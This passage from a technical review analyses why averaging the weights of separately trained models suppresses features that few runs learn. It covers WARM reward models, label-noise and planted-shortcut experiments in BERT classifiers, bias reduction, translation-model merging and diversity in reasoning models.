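Suppose that a training run learns feature $j$ with probability $q_j$. In a run that learns it, the feature has an influence of 1, and in the other runs it has none. Averaging the outputs of very many runs therefore gives it an influence of $q_j$. Weight averaging averages the feature masks and the class weights separately and then multiplies them, so the influence becomes

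$$q_j\times q_j=q_j^2.$$

A feature that every run learns keeps its full influence under both methods. A feature that a fifth of the runs learn keeps 1/5 of its influence under output averaging but 1/25 under weight averaging. For two models, the same calculation gives shared features a weight of 4 under weight averaging and 2 under output averaging, relative to features that only one model learns. Ramé and colleagues add that in a network with $L$ layers the influence would be $q_j^L$, which would suppress rare features even more.

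This is compatible with the claim that averaging helps by using more spurious features, though the two may seem to conflict. Suppose every run learns the same 5 invariant features and a random 20 of 100 spurious ones. The table shows how much influence each kind of feature has after averaging very many runs.

| | Total invariant influence | Total spurious influence | Influence of each spurious feature used |
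|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| Output average | 5 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Weight average | 5 | 4 | 0.04 |

Output averaging spreads the same total spurious influence over more features. Weight averaging also spreads the influence, but it reduces the total as well. The reduction is smaller with fewer runs. On average, the total would be 12 for two runs and about 6.7 for six.

The result depends on the runs learning different spurious features. If every run learned the same one, that feature would keep its full influence, just as an invariant feature does. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect that if each reward model relies mainly on the length of a summary, the average will too.

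They nevertheless describe weight averaging as selecting "invariant" mechanisms, meaning features that all the runs learn. These features may not be invariant in the usual sense, because a feature can be easy to learn but unreliable under shift, like the single colour cue in SingleColorMNIST.

### The label-noise experiment

Ramé and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging by training reward models to judge summaries of Reddit posts. They swapped the labels in 25% of the training pairs, so that the worse summary was marked as better. A model can fit these wrong labels only by memorising them. If each run memorises them through different features, weight averaging should remove more of this memorisation than output averaging.

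The results, which the paper gives only as plots, fit this prediction. Weight averaging matched the wrong labels less often than output averaging, by up to about 6 percentage points. It was also slightly less accurate on training pairs with correct labels. It was as accurate or slightly more accurate on new pairs from the same source, and more accurate on summaries from other models, by up to about 2 points. Without swapped labels, the two methods had almost the same accuracy under distribution shift.

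The experiment shows that weight averaging reduces memorisation, but not that it does so by suppressing features that few runs learn. The weight average also fits the correct training labels less well, so it may just fit all the training data less closely. Comparing it with a single model trained for less time that fits the data equally loosely would help separate these explanations. Memorised labels also differ from spurious features such as length or background, which predict the label across many training examples.

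In the main RLHF experiment, Ramé and colleagues trained one language model with a weight average of six reward models and another with the best single reward model. The first model's summaries won 79.4% of comparisons against the second's. The judge was the same large language model that had labelled the reward models' training data, so the win rate measures how well the summaries satisfied that judge. Because the baseline was a single reward model, the result also doesn't show whether averaging weights was better than averaging outputs. A language model trained on the averaged outputs of two reward models did worse than one trained on the weight average of two. This evidence is more relevant, but it doesn't identify the features responsible.

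The two-class test proposed earlier for image models would also suit reward models, because a comparison between two summaries has only two possible answers. If weight averaging corrected many pairs that both reward models get wrong, it could not be because their wrong answers were scattered over different classes.

### Planted shortcuts in text classifiers

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, come closest to testing the argument in language models because they knew which shortcuts each model had learned. They fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In a smaller part of the training data, they inserted special tokens that determined the label regardless of what the review said. In one version, the label depended on which of two tokens appeared, and in another, on their order. Each classifier learned its shortcut almost perfectly while also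 learning to judge ordinary reviews.

They then averaged the weights of pairs of classifiers that had learned different shortcuts. The model halfway between the two still judged ordinary reviews well but followed neither shortcut. When the two classifiers shared one shortcut and each had also learned one of its own, the average kept the shared one, with a small drop in accuracy, and tended to lose the others. An average of six classifiers with six different shortcuts scored close to chance on all the shortcut tests and judged ordinary reviews better than the individual classifiers did.

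These results agree with the calculation in *WARM*, where features that all the models share keep their influence and the others fade. They fit less well with the idea that the average uses the spurious features of both originals, since it seems to use neither. But the shortcut tests measure only the final answer. The tokens in these tests often contradict the review, so the text could nearly always outweigh a shortcut that kept a quarter of its original influence, and the shortcut would appear to be forgotten. Measuring how much the scores change when a token is added would show whether the shortcut has disappeared or only weakened.

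Averaging the classifiers also worked better than would be expected from the barriers that Juneja and colleagues found between BERT classifiers. The weights in this experiment may have stayed compatible because the shortcuts applied to only part of the data and all the classifiers had learned to judge ordinary reviews.

Zaman and colleagues found a similar effect with social biases. They trained one model on tweets whose labels correlated with the author's gender and another on tweets whose labels correlated with the author's age. Averaging the two models reduced the measured biases by up to 68% without harming task performance. As with the shortcuts, the two models had different biases by design. Models trained on the same biased data would probably share their biases, and averaging would then preserve them.

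### When the output is text

The toy model has a fixed list of classes, one of which is correct. A language model writes text one token at a time, and each token affects the choice of the next. Many texts may be good answers to the same prompt, so it is often unclear what counts as two models making different mistakes.

There is no fixed list of spurious features either, because a feature that misleads a model on one task may be essential for another. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) reports that merging separately fine-tuned translation models suppressed language-specific features, especially in the upper layers, and that the models translated worse as a result. The problem was greater when the models being merged translated into different languages. Features that represented meaning across languages remained relatively compatible, so averaging again favoured what the models shared.

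Studies of generated text also often use "diversity" to mean variety in the output rather than the use of many features. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested models on maths problems and measured Pass@1, the chance that one attempt is correct, and Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each one on every attempt. Both have a Pass@1 of 50%, but Pass@4 is 50% for the first and 94% for the second.

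As fine-tuning continued, Pass@1 rose, but Pass@k soon fell because the models kept repeating the same solution. Averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint improved both measures. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, also increased variety but made individual attempts less accurate, so the benefit of averaging does not come only from making the model less confident.

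These results do not test whether the averaged model uses more features. A model could use many features and still give the same answer every time, since combining more features makes predictions more consistent in the toy model. It could also give varied answers while using only a few features.

The same caution applies to *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models Before and After Alignment* (Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka, 2026), which combined the lower layers of a model trained on human preferences with the upper layers of its base version, without averaging any weights. It compared ten outputs per prompt by wording and by meaning. The combined models' outputs nearly always varied more in meaning than the preference-trained model's. This suggests that the upper layers affect how varied the content is, but it does not show which features they use.

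*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that ensembles of small language models did better than larger single models on shifted data, but training objectives designed to make the members more diverse did not appear to help, even after many variations. Training on difficult examples either led to the same solutions as ordinary ensembles or ran into spurious correlations. Either these objectives failed to produce useful differences between the models, or the ensembles' advantage did not depend on having more diverse features.
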